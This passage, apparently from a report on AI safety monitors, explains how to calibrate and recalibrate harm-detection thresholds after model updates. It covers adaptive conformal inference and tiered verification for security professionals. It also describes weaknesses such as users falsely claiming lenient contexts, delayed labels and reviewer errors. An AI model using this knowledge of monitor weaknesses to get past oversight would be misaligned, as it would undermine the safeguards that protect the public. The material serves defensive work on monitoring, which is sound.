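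Counting how many stored harmless prompts exceed the old threshold after an update is a much better way to detect a changed false-alarm rate than checking AUROC. Across all the layers studied in the first group of updates, the count identified 93.6% of the cases in which the false-alarm rate had at least doubled or halved, and cleared 88.6% of the rest. A check based on AUROC identified only 1.9% of the changed cases. A general test for changed scores, using the same statistic as Leong's detector, identified 96.6% but cleared only 54.3% of the rest.

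The operator can then use the same prompts to set a new threshold. Doing so with 1,000 stored harmless prompts brought the average false-alarm rate to between 0.98% and 1.02%, against a target of 1%, in all nine comparisons where the researchers reported it. Resetting the threshold didn't necessarily restore detection, though. After the first Mistral update in the table, the recalibrated probe caught 35% of harmful prompts, down from 40% before the update.

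Recalibrating on unlabelled live traffic is riskier. The researchers tried setting the new threshold so that it flagged the same share of traffic as the old one. This worked when 1% of prompts were harmful both before and after the update. When the harmful share rose to 5%, the detection rate fell to between 21% and 32%. The new threshold was far too high because it still flagged the same share of traffic, even though more prompts were harmful.

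After a model update, a monitor that scores the model's outputs is harder to recalibrate than one that scores prompts. The new version may answer the stored prompts differently, so the operator has to run them again and check that the new outputs are harmless. With conditional thresholds, the operator has to do this for each stratum. If the strata depend on how often the model fails, the operator may also have to redefine them, because a task that was hard for the old version may be easy for the new one.

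### Adjusting the threshold continuously

An operator could also let the threshold respond to its own mistakes. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, propose a method that does this without assuming anything about how the data change. Applied to false alarms, it replaces the real target α with a working target α(t), which changes over time. The monitor flags an output if its score is above the level that a share 1 − α(t) of recent harmless scores stay below. After each harmless output, the working target becomes

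α(t + 1) = α(t) + γ × (α − error(t))

where error(t) is 1 if the output caused a false alarm and 0 if it didn't, and γ is a small step size.

Gibbs and Candès used a step size of γ = 0.005. With that step size and a 1% target, a false alarm lowers the working target from 1% to about 0.5%, which raises the threshold. Undoing the change takes 99 harmless outputs without a false alarm. If false alarms become more common for any reason, the threshold keeps rising until the rate is back near 1%.

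The long-run false-alarm rate has to approach the target because the working target can't drift far. If it falls below zero, the threshold becomes infinite and false alarms stop, so the working target rises again. If it goes above one, every output triggers an alarm, so it falls. The upward and downward steps must therefore nearly balance, which is possible only if about 1% of harmless outputs cause false alarms. After T harmless outputs, the gap between the actual rate and the target is at most

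(max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ) / (T × γ)

With these settings, the bound reaches one percentage point after about 19,900 harmless outputs.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on predictions of how much stock prices would fluctuate, with a 10% error target. For the 12 stocks they examined, the error rate over any two years stayed close to the target. A version that didn't adapt missed the target badly for some stocks, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

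Their step size is less suitable for a monitor with a 1% target. Three false alarms in a row would push the working target below zero and switch the monitor off for roughly the next 97 harmless outputs. A step size one-tenth as large would avoid this, but the monitor would adapt more slowly and the bound would take about ten times as long to reach one percentage point.

The method also requires prompt feedback on whether each decision was right. Investors learn the next day how much a price moved, but Leong points out that labels for safety classifiers usually don't arrive in real time, so a problem may go unnoticed for days or weeks. Limiting false alarms is easier than limiting misses. If reviewers check every alarm, they find all the false ones, and the operator can treat unflagged outputs as harmless with little error when harm is rare. To limit misses, reviewers would have to search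 the unflagged outputs for harm. In either case, a reviewer who mistakes harmful outputs for harmless ones will make the monitor more lenient.

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that the guarantee is also weaker than the usual one, because it holds only on average over the stream of data. A monitor could have a 2% false-alarm rate for six months and no false alarms for the next six. It could also keep flagging hard inputs more often than easy ones. Giving each stratum its own working target would fix the second problem, but a stratum with a tenth of the traffic would adapt about ten times more slowly.

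### Users who choose their context

Users may also try to influence the threshold. If some contexts get a more lenient threshold, people who want harmful help have a reason to claim that their requests come from those contexts. Setting the threshold using only features that are fixed before the model starts doesn't prevent this, because users can influence some of those features.

Suppose an operator has 100,000 users, of whom 1,000 are security professionals and 100 want help with attacks. Harmless security work often looks suspicious, so the operator might relax the threshold for anyone who claims to do it. If all the professionals and all 100 potential attackers make the claim, the attackers make up about 9% of the group with the relaxed threshold, compared with 0.1% of all users. A claim is evidence of good intentions only if harmless users are more likely to make it than harmful ones.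 Here they are less likely to make it, so the operator would do better to ignore the claim.

Verification makes false claims harder, but it has to stop nearly all of them. If checks turned away 90 of the 100 attackers and none of the professionals, 1% of the lenient group would still be attackers, ten times the average rate. The checks would have to turn away 99 attackers for the group to be as safe as the general population.

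Verification also makes exclusion possible, because a verified user who gets caught may lose access for good, while an anonymous one can open another account. Even if the lenient threshold catches only 37% of harmful outputs, as the higher threshold does in World A, someone who produces ten of them has about a 1% chance of avoiding an alarm on all ten, assuming each is caught or missed independently.

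Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a release of this kind. In November 2026, the AI company released one underlying model under two names. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is available to all users. Organizations working on beneficial applications in those fields can apply for Mythos. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, many queries that Fable's safeguards flag go to a less capable model, so a false alarm often means a weaker answer rather than a refusal.

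Fable's stricter safeguards may have little effect on most users. On a benchmark of scientific tasks for agents, the model scored 74.6% as Fable and 75.3% as Mythos, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes such gaps to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervened. People who work in security or biology presumably notice the safeguards much more.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out how security professionals can get adjusted safeguards on Mythos and several other models. There are three tiers:

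- Defense Access covers work such as analyzing malware and responding to attacks. Individuals can apply with a government photo ID, and organizations have to verify their business.
- Red Team Access covers authorized attempts to break into systems. It is open only to organizations, which have to provide evidence such as professional accreditation or past test reports, and allows up to 75 users.
- Specialized Access covers tests of critical infrastructure, such as power grids. Anthropic reviews these applications with the US government and allows up to 25 users.

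Anthropic requires more evidence from applicants when the potential harm is greater. It prefers evidence it can check independently, such as a public registry, to anything the applicant controls. It generally keeps members' data to check for misuse, and it can withdraw access. Some activities, such as extortion and mass destruction of data, are prohibited in every tier, which limits how much anyone can gain by getting into a more lenient one.

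The tiers change which work is allowed, and adjusting the safeguards may mean using different classifiers as well as different thresholds, so this isn't purely a case of different thresholds for the same harm. False alarms can also continue after verification, since Anthropic warns approved users that the safeguards may still block permitted work.

Verified context also has drawbacks. A student or hobbyist with a harmless question may be unable to meet the requirements or unwilling to hand over an ID, and will keep getting the stricter safeguards. Verification also doesn't show whether the account holder is the person using the account, so Anthropic requires members to use multi-factor authentication and replace their access keys at least every seven days. From December 15, 2026, even the lowest tier will no longer allow long-lived keys.

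Difficulty is harder to verify than identity because there is no registry to check it against. A user may be able to make an easy request look hard by adding irrelevant complications. An operator can reduce this risk by measuring difficulty from things that are hard for the user to fake, such as the code base the agent actually has to work on, and by limiting how far difficulty alone can raise the threshold.
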